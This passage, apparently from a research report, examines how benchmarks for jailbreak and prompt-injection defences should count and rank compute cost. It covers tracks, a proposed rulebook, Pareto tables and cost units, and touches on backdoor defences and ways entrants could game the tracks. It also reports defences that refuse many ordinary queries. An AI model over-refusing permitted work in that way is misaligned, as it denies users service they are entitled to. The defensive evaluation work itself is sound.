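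Architecture caps can be just as arbitrary. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a contest for image classifiers, required every classifier to be stateless, meaning it could not remember earlier images. The organisers wanted to stop defenders from memorising the original pictures and recognising the attacker's altered versions. Yet *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a stateful defence as part of the system that won MLSEC's defender challenge. Mosquera's system, described in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, also used one and came second the following year. It kept fingerprints of malware it had already detected and compared new files with them. Both contests' rules are defensible, because defenders could use memory to exploit the format of the image contest, while a malware scanner can reasonably remember what it has seen. But a developer who read only the image contest's rules might have given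 up on a good idea for malware detection.

How much computation a time limit allows also depends on the machine. *CAAD 2018* (2018), an entrant's account of a later contest with the same 500-second limit, specifies 24 GB of memory and a Tesla K80 graphics processor, and counts start-up time towards the total. In 2017, the best of the organisers' own baseline defences took 17 seconds per batch, so the limit allowed about 29 times as long. Only three of the nine test-time defences in the previous section, those from Kang, Qian and Alfarra, would have fitted within that multiple. On a machine ten times as fast, the limit would allow about 290 times the baseline, and seven of the nine would fit. The comparison is rough because the defences ran on other images and classifiers, but it shows how faster hardware can bring an unchanged method within the limit a few years later, when there may be no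 contest left in which to test it.

Giving every entrant the same machine solves the problem within one contest. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes a planned intrusion-detection contest that does this so that the organisers can ignore processor and memory use. This approach doesn't make scores comparable between years, and it doesn't work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where the delay also depends on how many other customers are using it. SaTML's limits on characters and calls avoid that difficulty.

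### Entries that fill the allowance

A cap may also encourage developers to use everything it allows, since they gain nothing by using less. The 2017 contest limited both attacks and defences to 500 seconds per batch. Nine of the ten leading attacks (the top five in each of two attack tracks) had median times of 392 to 497 seconds, so their developers evidently designed them to use nearly all of the time allowed. The top five defences, however, took between 51 and 129 seconds.

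This is probably because most of the attacks worked by repetition. An attacker who adjusts a picture in many small steps can keep adding steps until time runs out. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defence, which cleaned up each picture for four classifiers and averaged their results. More time would have helped it only if its developers had added more networks. Defences that run an optimisation loop, or pass a message through a language model several times, are more like the 2017 attacks, so under a cap, entries of this kind would probably run close to the limit.

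Even when no entry uses its full allowance, differences in running time do not affect the ranking. The winner was faster than the other four leading defences, as its developers pointed out, but this did not improve its score. The defence in 24th place took only 17 seconds and had the best worst-case accuracy of any entry. It labelled 53.6% of the images correctly under the attack that hurt it most, compared with 11.8% for the winner under its own worst attack. The contest ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks, so an operator who wanted a fast defence without a severe weakness would have had to look well below the top.

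Organisers can encourage developers to save computation by including its cost in the score. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML)* (2022) describes a malware-detection challenge whose cost model combined each product's decision time and resource use with the estimated cost of missed attacks and false alarms. A slow product could still win if it prevented enough damage, but the organisers first had to put a price on each part of the model.

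## The case for separate tracks by cost

With a single cap, organisers must decide how much computation a defence may use before they know who will use it. They can instead run several tracks, each with its own limit and ranking. The argument for this is that defences that use little computation serve different needs from those that use a lot. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), for example, compares a defence applied in training with one applied while the model is answering. It recommends the first where answers must come quickly or the inputs have many dimensions, and the second for simpler inputs, if the operator can accept some extra time and memory use in return for easier training. Because the choice depends on the operator's situation, a single ranking of the two would help neither kind of operator.

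Results at one limit can also be a poor guide to results at another. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports results from a benchmark in which agents write rules for detecting cyberattacks. Given enough turns, GLM-5.3-flash, a model anyone can download, matched the strongest closed models for less than a tenth of their cost. At the benchmark's published limit of 70 messages, the results did not distinguish the leading downloadable models from the leading closed ones.

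No known public benchmark ranks adversarial defences in separate tracks by cost. The tracks in *VanillaBench* separate data sets and kinds of attack. Most benchmarks for jailbreak defences could not sort their entries by cost because they don't record overhead. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and only five record a defence's overhead. The precedents therefore come from other fields, and most separate entries by something other than cost.

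### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run machine-learning models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs it in two divisions. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, Closed-division entrants must use the same model as the organisers' reference implementation, while Open-division entrants may change or retrain the model.

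Dell Technologies, which has entered the Closed division, says that in the benchmarks for running trained models, the steps before and after the model's run must also be equivalent to the reference. Entrants may calibrate the model to use less precise numbers, which makes it faster, but may not retrain it. In the Open division they don't have to reach the accuracy target, but they must state the accuracy they obtained and the latency limits they worked under. The training benchmarks are stricter. According to 2020 slides by the founders of MLPerf, the data set and target quality are fixed in both divisions, and only the choice of model is left open.

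A reader can therefore attribute a difference between two Closed results to the hardware and software. Only Open results can show whether a smaller model would have done the job faster, but two Open entries may differ in model, accuracy and latency at once, which makes it hard to tell why one was faster.

Neither division limits how much compute a submission can use. An example in MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* compares a Closed result from 8 chips with another from 16, which the rules permit if the text states the number of chips. The useful precedent for a defence benchmark is the fixed model, because if everybody defends the same model, readers can learn something about the defences from differences in ASR.

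The guidelines also require anyone who compares an Open result with a Closed one to identify every way in which the Open result would not have qualified as Closed. A company has three business days to take down a statement that breaks the rules after MLCommons reports it, and MLCommons can bar offenders from future rounds. Entrants can make Open results easier to compare by keeping to the Closed constraints. AMD did this when it entered a version of the Llama 2 70B model in the Open division, and it invited readers to compare the result with those in the Closed division.

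### Time and machines in solver contests

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for programs that try to prove that a neural network behaves as specified, for instance that no permitted change to a picture alters its label. Whoever proposes a set of test problems also sets a time limit for each one. The limits in a set may total at most six hours, which allows six problems of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes. The organisers measure each program's startup time on tiny networks and subtract it from the program's running time. Each team can choose from several Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, so programs that need a graphics processor can run on different hardware from those that don't.

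These rules show what each program can prove with the same time and roughly the same money, but not whether a program that failed after 3.6 minutes would have succeeded in an hour. VNN-COMP (2025) created its regular and extended tracks from participants' votes on the proposed test sets, not by cost.

A closer precedent is the SAT Competition, for programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. SAT Competition's *Parallel and Cloud Track Submissions* (2026) describes two tracks with different computing resources, both run on Amazon's servers. Programs in each track compete with others that had similar resources, and the winner of one track may do poorly in the other. Unlike a logical formula, however, an attacker can adapt to the defence it faces. A defence's score depends partly on the attacker, so giving defenders equal resources doesn't make the test equal if attackers' resources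 still differ.

### ARC Prize's two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts agents into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A harness is the software that connects a model to such a test and controls what the model receives at each turn. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

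| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost to nearest $100, Standard | Cost to nearest $100, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

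The Standard harness lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions. A model may do better with its developer's own software, and the Provider Adapter shows how well it does in that case. But if two companies' models run with different adapters, a difference in score could come from either the model or the adapter.

This separation isn't by cost either, and a system's description can be a poor guide to its cost. The Provider Adapter does more for the model than the Standard harness does, yet it was cheaper at every level of effort. On the Standard harness, the run without reasoning cost the most, almost twice as much as the run with maximum reasoning. ARC Prize does have one category with strict limits on computation, for systems from its Kaggle contests, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels separately.

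Labels did not stop people from comparing scores across the two harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admitted that it had published a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, without mentioning that the harnesses differed. Some of the gap surely came from the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations affected its results. A defence benchmark with several tracks would face the same problem, and would need to print the right comparison next to each score instead of relying on readers to find it.

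### FrontierMath Erdős and the fixed budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model had to write a proof or disproof that a computer program could verify. In the official run, five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the others solved none.

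The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. It solved five problems across all attempts. The official run cost roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states twice that the total of five is not a benchmark result.

The official score compares the five models under the same budget, so it gives little evidence of what any of them could do with more money. The five solutions give some evidence of this for Astra, but they cannot support a ranking because no other model received the same extra attempts. They also don't isolate the effect of the budget, because the number of attempts and the set-up changed as well. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, keeps these results separate on its website. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17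 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, and marks whether each solution came from an official run, another of Epoch's attempts or somebody else.

Even a simple dollar limit was difficult to apply. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The researchers recalculated the cost of every attempt and removed a third solution from the official run because it had cost $405. They could not correct for the incorrect balance shown to Astra during the attempts, which may have affected how it paced its work.

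The cost of the same task also varied a lot between attempts. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each. If organisers measured the cost of an agent's defence with one run on each of a few tasks, this variation could put the defence in the wrong track.

### Drawing the line by structure or by measurement

Organisers can set the boundaries between tracks by what a defence does or by measuring how much computation it uses.

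Xu and colleagues' survey offers ready-made labels for a structural line. Besides sorting jailbreak defences by when they use computation, it records whether each one needs an extra language model. Together, the labels sort some of the 20 defences as follows:

| When the cost falls | No extra language model | Extra language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | CircuitBreaker, Safe-RLHF | None |
| Single pass | SelfReminder, JBShield | Llama Guard, Aligner |
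| Iterative (several rounds per query) | SmoothLLM, Erase-and-check | AutoDefense |

An organiser can assign these labels from a description or the code, without running the defence. They don't change when a company lowers its prices or somebody tests the defence on a faster machine. They also group methods that work in similar ways, which helps researchers judge which of two guard models is better.

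But the table's categories are a poor guide to cost. Llama Guard and Aligner share a cell, although Aligner's delay was about 36 times as long in the measurements described earlier. SmoothLLM needs no second model, but its repeated runs of the main one can easily take more compute than one call to a small guard. An operator with a fixed budget could find a defence that fits it in any row of the table, but at least two rows could also contain one that exceeds it.

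To separate tracks by measurement, organisers calculate each defence's overhead ratio and set thresholds. They might have a light track for ratios up to 1.25, a medium track up to 3 and a heavy track up to 10. In the earlier email assistant example, defence A, at 1.1 times the base cost, would be in the light track, C, at twice the cost, in the medium track, and B, at four times the cost, in the heavy track.

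Dividing tracks at a measured overhead ratio sorts defences by the computational overhead the operator will bear, and it works for designs that nobody had thought of when the organisers wrote the rules. However, a defence can fall into different tracks depending on whether the ratio is measured in tokens or seconds, and either ratio can change with the tasks. A measured threshold is still a better basis for these tracks than structural labels, which describe a defence's design rather than its overhead. Printing the labels next to each entry would help readers find similar designs.

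### How entrants could game the tracks

If tracks are separated by a structural feature such as the number of model calls, developers can change a defence's track by merging calls. Suppose an agent receives 20 tool results of 300 tokens each, and a guard model needs 200 tokens of instructions every time it runs. Checking each result separately takes 20 calls and 10,000 input tokens, while checking them all together at the end takes one call and 6,200 tokens. Merging the calls moves the defence from the highest-compute track to the lowest, although it still reads 62% as many tokens. It also makes the defence less useful, because the agent may already have followed a planted instruction before the guard runs.

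Counting tokens instead of calls would remove most of the advantage, but developers can still aim for just below a measured limit, as the makers of the attacks in the 2017 contest did with their 500 seconds. If a defence consults a large model only when something looks suspicious enough, its developer can raise that threshold until the average ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.95, and enter the medium track. If the developer knows the benchmark's tasks, the ratio may hold only for those, and may be higher for an operator with different traffic.

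Measurement error makes results near a threshold even less reliable. The training edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* estimates that times vary by about 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others, even after averaging several runs. With an error of 5%, a defence with a measured ratio of 2.95 could have a true ratio from about 2.8 to 3.1.

The most damaging trick is to choose a more expensive base model. If a guard adds $0.02 to each task and the base agent costs $0.01, the total is $0.03 and the overhead ratio is 3. If the developer switches to an agent that costs $0.10, the total rises to $0.12 but the ratio falls to 1.2. The same guard moves from the medium track to the light one, even though the operator now pays four times as much per task.

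The stronger base model may also resist more attacks on its own. Suppose its ASR is 10% and the guard reduces it to 8%. The guard would then rank well ahead of defence B, which has an ASR of 15%, even though B started from 50%. Xu and colleagues use the defence success rate, which is the share of previously successful attacks that a defence stops. In this example, it is 20% for the guard and 70% for B. If every entrant has to use the same base system, ASR and defence success rate give the same ranking, and entrants can't gain by switching models.

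### A specimen rulebook

The eight rules below are a proposal. No benchmark has adopted them as a set, and the numbers are examples that organisers would need to test.

1. The organisers supply the base system, including the model, the agent software, its tools and its prompts, and freeze it before entries open. Entrants may retrain the model, because some defences consist of that, but may not replace it.

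If entrants start with different models, the results partly reflect those differences. *TARE* (2026) found this problem in BackdoorBench, a leaderboard for defences against hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. Two of the defences started with models whose accuracy differed by up to 31.0 points and produced models that were all within 3.5 points of each other. Whether such a defence appeared to reduce accuracy therefore depended heavily on the model's initial accuracy. It is harder to keep the starting model fixed when a company runs it on its own servers, so *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed tests of language models, asks the company to name the version and agree not to update it during the evaluation.

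2. Entrants declare every model call that the defence can make, with the model used, the event that triggers the call and the maximum number per task. The organisers compare the declaration with their logs and print it beside the result.

The declaration doesn't affect the ranking, so nobody can improve their place by merging calls. Operators can learn from it whether the defence needs a second model, which may matter more than the number of tokens if they cannot send private data to another company. It also helps the organisers find calls to outside servers that their own meters would not record.

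3. The organisers measure the overhead ratio themselves, over several runs on tasks that entrants have not seen, and assign the track accordingly. If the measured range crosses a threshold, the entry goes into the costlier track.

Unseen tasks make it harder to tune a defence to a threshold, and the rule for borderline cases removes the reward for staying just below it. The organisers should use the same frozen version of the defence to measure cost, clean utility and ASR. Otherwise a developer could submit a lenient setting for the cost test and a strict one for the attacks. EEMBC, which wrote the energy rules for a benchmark of small devices, similarly requires energy, performance and verification tests to run on the same firmware so that the three scores are consistent.

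4. A defence must keep at least 95% of the base system's clean utility.

Without a floor on ordinary task completion, a defence like Tool Filter, which saves tokens largely by stopping the agent from working, would easily qualify for the light track. The email assistant completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks without a defence, so a defended version would have to complete at least 76 to meet the floor. The organisers should also publish the exact number completed, since a pass mark alone has the same weakness here as in MLSEC.

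5. Every defence in every track faces the same standard attacks, and adaptive attackers get the same budget against each one.

If the heavy track used stronger attacks than the light track, readers could not tell how much the extra computation had improved robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a framework that applies the principle of equal conditions to attacks on image classifiers. It runs every attack under the same strict constraints and keeps the best result found within the budget, even if the attack later moved on to a worse one. Adaptive attacks can't be identical, since each is designed for a particular defence, but the organisers can give every attacker the same budget.

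6. A defence may enter any track costlier than its own, but never a cheaper one.

Letting defences enter tracks above their own compute level prevents a weak defence from winning merely because better rivals use too little compute to qualify. If defence C were the only entry in the medium track, it would come first, although defence A is more robust and uses less compute. When A enters as well, it wins, and the organisers don't need to test it again because it never used the extra allowance. Similarly, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* kept the results of five of the seven closed models from a lower budget because none of their runs had reached that budget's limit.

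7. At the top of each costlier track, the organisers print the best result from any cheaper track, with its overhead ratio.

This rule ensures that the comparison appears even when developers don't enter their defences in a heavier track, which Rule 6 permits but doesn't require. In the heavy track, A's 20% at 1.1 times the base cost would appear just above B's 15% at 4 times. The rule also makes mistakes like the one with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol less likely, because the fair comparison is on the same page as the headline score.

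8. The organisers review the thresholds once a year, announce them before entries open, and publish the previous year's results under both the old and the new ones.

Prices and hardware change, so a limit that once separated two kinds of defence may stop doing so. Annual revision is normal for contests. VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled its final rules for 1 May and the deadline for finished programs for 30 June. Publishing results under both the old and new limits shows how far the ranking depends on the organisers' choices. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) similarly recalculated the results of AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms with separate rulesets, under different rules and with some tests left out. Organisers could report a new track's results without ranking them in the first year. *LLM Olympiad* suggests this for complete systems, whose rules need more time to mature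 than those for models alone.

These rules would make a lot of work for the organisers, who would have to run the base system as well as every defence and repeat the cost measurements. Separate tracks also need enough entrants. MLSEC received only two valid defences in 2020, and splitting so few across three tracks would produce winners without competition. Upward entry would help fill the heavier tracks but could leave the light one empty. A benchmark that small would do better to put all its entries in one list.

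## The case for one table that shows cost beside robustness

Tracks lose information even when there are enough entries to fill them. If the medium track covers overhead ratios from 1.25 to 3, a defence with a ratio of 1.3 gets no credit for having much lower overhead than one at 2.9, while two defences at 1.24 and 1.26 appear in separate rankings. A boundary also relies on a single unit of overhead. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) compares its own defence, Tool-Guard, with others on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions. Tool-Guard was slower than a rival called Progent but used fewer tokens. Organisers who print both time and tokens beside the ASR, as *MetaPI* already does with tokens, don't have to draw a boundary, and whoever will run the defence can use both figures to choose one.

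Developers often don't publish enough for anyone to choose between defences. *The Price of Safety* (2026) found that most papers on defending an agent's long-term memory against planted false entries report only the attack success rate, and a few add one figure for utility. The effects they leave out can be large. On AgentDojo, false alarms from a detector of planted instructions cut GPT-4o's utility when not under attack from 69.0% to 41.5%.

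### The Security-Efficiency-Utility framework

In their 2025 survey of guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues proposed a framework that measures security, efficiency and utility together. They tested nine guards, four of them in two versions, against nine jailbreak attacks.

The framework has two measures of security. The ASR is the share of attacks that get past both the guard and the main model, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The pass rate is the share that get past the guard, whether or not the model then refuses. Efficiency also has two measures, both of them differences:

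extra delay = response time with the guard − response time without it

extra GPU memory = memory in use with the guard − memory in use without it

The delay can be negative when a guard blocks prompts early. The researchers measured utility by the false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocks. They used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't.

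The table gives results for six of the 13 versions, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the main model. "Pre" versions read the prompt before the model answers, and "Post" versions read the prompt and the answer together. The speed, memory and false-alarm columns use the survey's scale, on which the best of the 13 scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The composite score averages all five measures after they are converted to that scale.

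| Guard | ASR | Pass rate | Speed | Memory | False alarms | Composite score | Rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Llama Guard (Post) | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 2 |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | 15.0% | 36.1% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 3 |
| GuardReasoner (Post) | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 11 |
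| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 12 |
| GuardReasoner (Pre) | 13.5% | 28.0% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 13 |

Prompt Guard is a classifier with 86 million parameters that adds almost no delay and uses almost no memory. The two versions of GuardReasoner, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, are at the high end of charts that run to 2.5 seconds of delay and 50 gigabytes of memory. The extra computation lowers the attack success rate by only two or three points more than Prompt Guard does. SelfDefend (Intent), which the survey describes as balanced, has a second language model check the prompt while the main model is answering. This keeps the delay short, but it raises more false alarms than Prompt Guard.

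The separate columns also show trade-offs within a single design. WildGuard (Post) is slower than WildGuard (Pre) because it has to wait for the answer, but it wrongly flags fewer than 5% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with more than 10% for the Pre version. A ranking by ASR alone would place the Pre version ahead, at 14.3% against 15.8%.

### Eleven defences and their side effects

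In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how defences affect ordinary use. They ran 11 jailbreak defences on six open models and sorted the defences into four families. The only rule-based defence is a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Llama Guard and Self-Exam inspect the model's output. Six others, including Self-Defend, work on the input by adding instructions or examples, rewording the prompt, or asking the model to consider the user's intent. SmoothLLM and Retokenization alter the prompt, and SmoothLLM does so over several runs.

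The researchers counted tokens, time and energy on ordinary user queries from the Open Assistant data set. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B with one defence from each family, with the costs converted to overhead ratios:

| Defence | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary queries refused | Maths accuracy | Health accuracy | Overhead ratio, tokens | Overhead ratio, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
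| None | 7.5% | 1.6% | 81% | 53% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0% | 42.9% | 81% | 53% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Llama Guard | 6.0% | 2.8% | 81% | 15% | 2.26 | 0.99 |
| Self-Defend | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% | 14% | 1.31 | 1.08 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 1.6% | 55% | 51% | 5.98 | 6.02 |

SmoothLLM raised the average response time from 12.48 to 75.18 seconds and energy use by nearly the same proportion. Both increases are about 500% by Zhang and colleagues' own figures, though they report them as more than 400%. The perplexity filter added 8% to the time and 9% to the energy. Retokenization belongs to the same family as SmoothLLM, yet response time was 9% lower with it than with no defence.

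Each added column can change a reader's judgement of a defence. Self-Defend lowers accuracy on health questions from 53% to 14%, little better than guessing among up to ten answers, but it would look like the obvious choice in a table without that column. The perplexity filter fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary queries on all six models, compared with no more than 2.8% without a defence. Leaving out refusals would make it look harmless.

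The filter's figures are also hard to reconcile. The model produced 8% more output with the filter than without it, although the filter supposedly led to refusals for more than 40% of the same kind of query. Perhaps the cost figures cover only the queries that got through, or come from a different setting. This is a good reason to measure cost and utility on the same runs.

The security column is the weakest part of the study. It uses the unsafe questions from XSTest, a test of excessive caution. These questions ask for harmful things directly, and no attacker adapted to the defences. SmoothLLM also had little chance to show a benefit, because the questions don't contain the computed attack strings it is designed to break. Zhang and colleagues report 250 unsafe questions, but rates such as 0.50% and 11.50% correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 200, not 250, so the paper has probably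 swapped the counts for the safe and unsafe sets. The models are also small and date from 2024. The study is therefore better evidence about side effects than about which defence stops more attacks.

### Five entries worked by hand

A reader can narrow down a table like this with the Pareto frontier. Take the email assistant again, with defences A, B and C from before and two more invented ones, D and E:

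| Defence | Overhead ratio | ASR | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 20% | 78% |
| D | 1.5 | 17% | 77% |
| C | 2 | 25% | 80% |
| B | 4 | 15% | 78% |
| E | 5 | 16% | 79% |

The entries are in order of computational cost. Setting clean utility aside for now, the reader can go down the list and keep each entry only if its ASR is lower than that of every entry above it. A stays because it has the lowest cost. D stays because its ASR is 17%, below A's 20%. C drops out because D has both a lower cost and a lower ASR. B stays at 15%, and E drops out because B is better on both measures. The frontier is A, D and B.

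Comparing these entries shows how much overhead each gain in robustness adds. Moving from A to D lowers ASR by 3 points and raises the overhead ratio by 0.4, a reduction of 7.5 points per unit of overhead. Moving from D to B lowers ASR by another 2 points but raises the ratio by 2.5, or only 0.8 points per unit. Many operators would stop at D, but the table also lists B for those who want the extra robustness.

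### The price inside a single score

Organisers who want one ranking can combine the columns. One formula for the email assistant is:

score = 100 − ASR − w × (overhead ratio − 1)

The weight w is the number of points of ASR that the organisers think one unit of overhead is worth. B wins if w is below 0.8, D wins if it is between 0.8 and 7.5, and A wins if it is above 7.5. These thresholds are the two rates from the previous calculation, so the choice of w decides which entry on the frontier comes first.

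A single published weight on cost can't suit every operator, because the cost of stopping an extra attack depends on how often attacks occur. Moving from D to B stops one more attack in 50. The assistant uses 10,000 tokens per task without a defence, so the move also adds 25,000 tokens to every task. If a million tokens cost $1, each extra attack stopped costs $12.50 when one task in ten contains an attack, and $1,250 when one task in 1,000 does.

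Under a weighted sum, a reasonable compromise can also lose at every possible weight. If D's ASR were 19.5%, D would still be on the frontier, but it would beat A only if w were below 1.25 and B only if w were above 1.8, so it would always lose to at least one of them.

The composite score in the survey by Wang and colleagues also fixes how much robustness a gain in speed is worth, although nobody chose that value deliberately. The score weights five measures equally and scales each from the worst guard's result to the best's. Attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 13.5% to 30.3%, so a guard loses as much by being the slowest instead of the fastest as it would by letting 16.8 more attacks in 100 succeed. As a result, GuardReasoner (Pre) has the lowest composite score despite having the lowest ASR. For an operator with idle processors and patient users, it makes more sense to average only the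 two security measures and the false-alarm score. This average moves GuardReasoner (Post) from eleventh place to first and Prompt Guard from first to seventh.

This scoring method also makes a guard's rank depend on which other guards are included. SmoothLLM had by far the highest ASR, so it alone sets the bottom of the scale. Without it, the worst ASR would be 23.9%, and each percentage point of ASR would count about 1.6 times as much. Llama Guard (Post), whose ASR is only slightly lower than 23.9%, would drop from second to fourth.

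Even the ASR column is a weighted average over nine attacks. One of them, X-Teaming, spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation and adapts as it goes. It succeeded 64% to 97% of the time, depending on the guard, while most of the others rarely worked. An operator who expects persistent attackers should look at the X-Teaming result instead of the average.

### Readers who look only at the top line

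People who want a winner may take whichever entry comes first in the table and ignore the other columns, much as TNW ignored the harnesses behind the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Even researchers who know the figures can give one column too little weight. Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based checks such as the perplexity filter as often "the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because the filter takes little compute and has little effect on test accuracy. But it also turns away more than two-fifths of ordinary queries, which would make an assistant useless to most operators.

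Organisers can reduce this problem by naming several winners. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which combines defences at different stages of a chatbot's work, lists one preferred configuration each for readers who prioritise security, utility and memory. Anyone who quotes one of these must at least say which priority it serves. The minimum for clean utility in the proposed track rulebook would help more, because it would remove entries like the perplexity filter before anyone could recommend them.

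### A frontier that excludes almost nothing

The frontier becomes less useful as measures are added, since an entry needs to do well on only one of them to stay. Adding clean utility puts all five invented defences on the frontier. C returns because it has the highest utility, and E returns because only C has higher utility than E, and C has a worse ASR.

Adding measures also enlarges the frontier in real results. On Wang and colleagues' published scores, six of the 13 guard versions are on the frontier for ASR and delay. Adding false alarms raises the count to 11, and using all five measures raises it to 12. Only GradSafe, which detects unsafe prompts from the model's gradients, is then off the frontier, because Prompt Guard beats it on all five.

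Some of these entries are on the frontier only because of differences too small to matter. Llama Guard (Pre) is there only because it is faster than Prompt Guard by a hundredth of the scale, and SelfDefend (Direct) has the same advantage over SelfDefend (Intent). If organisers treated such differences as ties, ten versions would remain.

Readers can shorten the list much further with their own requirements. If an operator needs a speed score of at least 0.9 and a false-alarm score of at least 0.8, only Prompt Guard, Llama Guard (Post) and the perplexity filter qualify, and the filter's ASR of 23.9% is no better than that of the undefended model. The choice between the other two depends on the main model. Prompt Guard has the lower ASR with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it relies heavily on that model to refuse the 59.7% of attacks it lets through. With a model that refuses less often, Llama Guard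 might be the better choice. Readers can see this dependence in the pass-rate column, which a frontier alone would leave out.

### Costs from different machines

A single table is misleading if its costs come from different set-ups. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, a leaderboard from a company that sells guards, has one latency column for all its jailbreak detectors. It lists 1.8267 for Claude 3 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic runs on its own servers, and 0.0527 for Guardrails AI's own small classifier. The unit is given as milliseconds but is almost certainly seconds. The figure for Claude presumably includes network and queueing delays as well as detection time.

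Latency results for SmoothLLM differ widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues found that it added 62.7 seconds per query to Llama-3.1-8B. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) also found that it had the largest latency among the defences compared, for a gain of only 3.8 points in security. Yet Wang and colleagues, using a related model and faster processors, measured a shorter delay for it than for four of the other guard versions. This may be because a powerful machine can process the altered copies of a prompt in parallel.

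Robustness results also differ between studies. In *SecurityLingua* (2025), SmoothLLM reduced the average attack success rate from 35% to 7%, but in the survey of guards it raised the rate from 23.7% to 30.3%. Much of this difference comes from the attacks used. In the survey, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG, which computes attack strings, from 13% to 2%, but raised that of an attack that works through conversation from 22.7% to 89.3%. Results also depend on how a defence is configured. The perplexity filter had the best false-alarm score in the survey because the researchers set its threshold so high that it let through 95.8% of attacks. A table should therefore give each entry's settings, and its organisers should rerun every defence themselves.

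If benchmark organisers can't run everything on one machine, they can report overhead ratios, measuring the base system on the same machine as the defence. Zhang and colleagues advise readers to treat their costs as relative. Across their six models, response times with SmoothLLM ranged from 46.67 to 150.05 seconds, but the overhead ratio stayed between 5.8 and 6.1.

Some defences have ratios that vary between models. Intention Analysis, which has the model work out what the user wants before answering, cut response time nearly in half on DeepSeek-V2-Lite but increased it by about a third on Llama-3.1-8B, largely because it changed how much text each model wrote. A ratio for such a defence applies only to the model it was measured on, so the table needs a separate row for each model.

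## How a defence's computation should be counted

Budget caps, tracks and comparison tables all require a measure of each defence's computation, and how two defences rank can depend on the unit, as it did for Tool-Guard and Progent. Organisers have to choose a unit before they can set a threshold, and they also have to decide which of a defence's model runs to count.

### Seven units

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Who can check it |
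|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | How often the defence runs a model | The size of the model and the length of each call | Anyone with the logs |
| Tokens | How much text the models read and write | The size of the model | Anyone with the logs |
| Floating-point operations | The amount of arithmetic | Time spent moving data | Anyone who knows the model's design |
| Latency | How long the user waits | Work that runs in parallel | Somebody with the same machine and the same load |
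| Peak memory | Whether the defence fits on a machine | How long it occupies the machine | Whoever runs the machine |
| Energy | Electricity, including that used to move data | The price of the hardware | Whoever runs the machine, with a power meter |
| Money | What an operator pays at given prices | Work that nobody has priced | Anyone with the logs and a price list |

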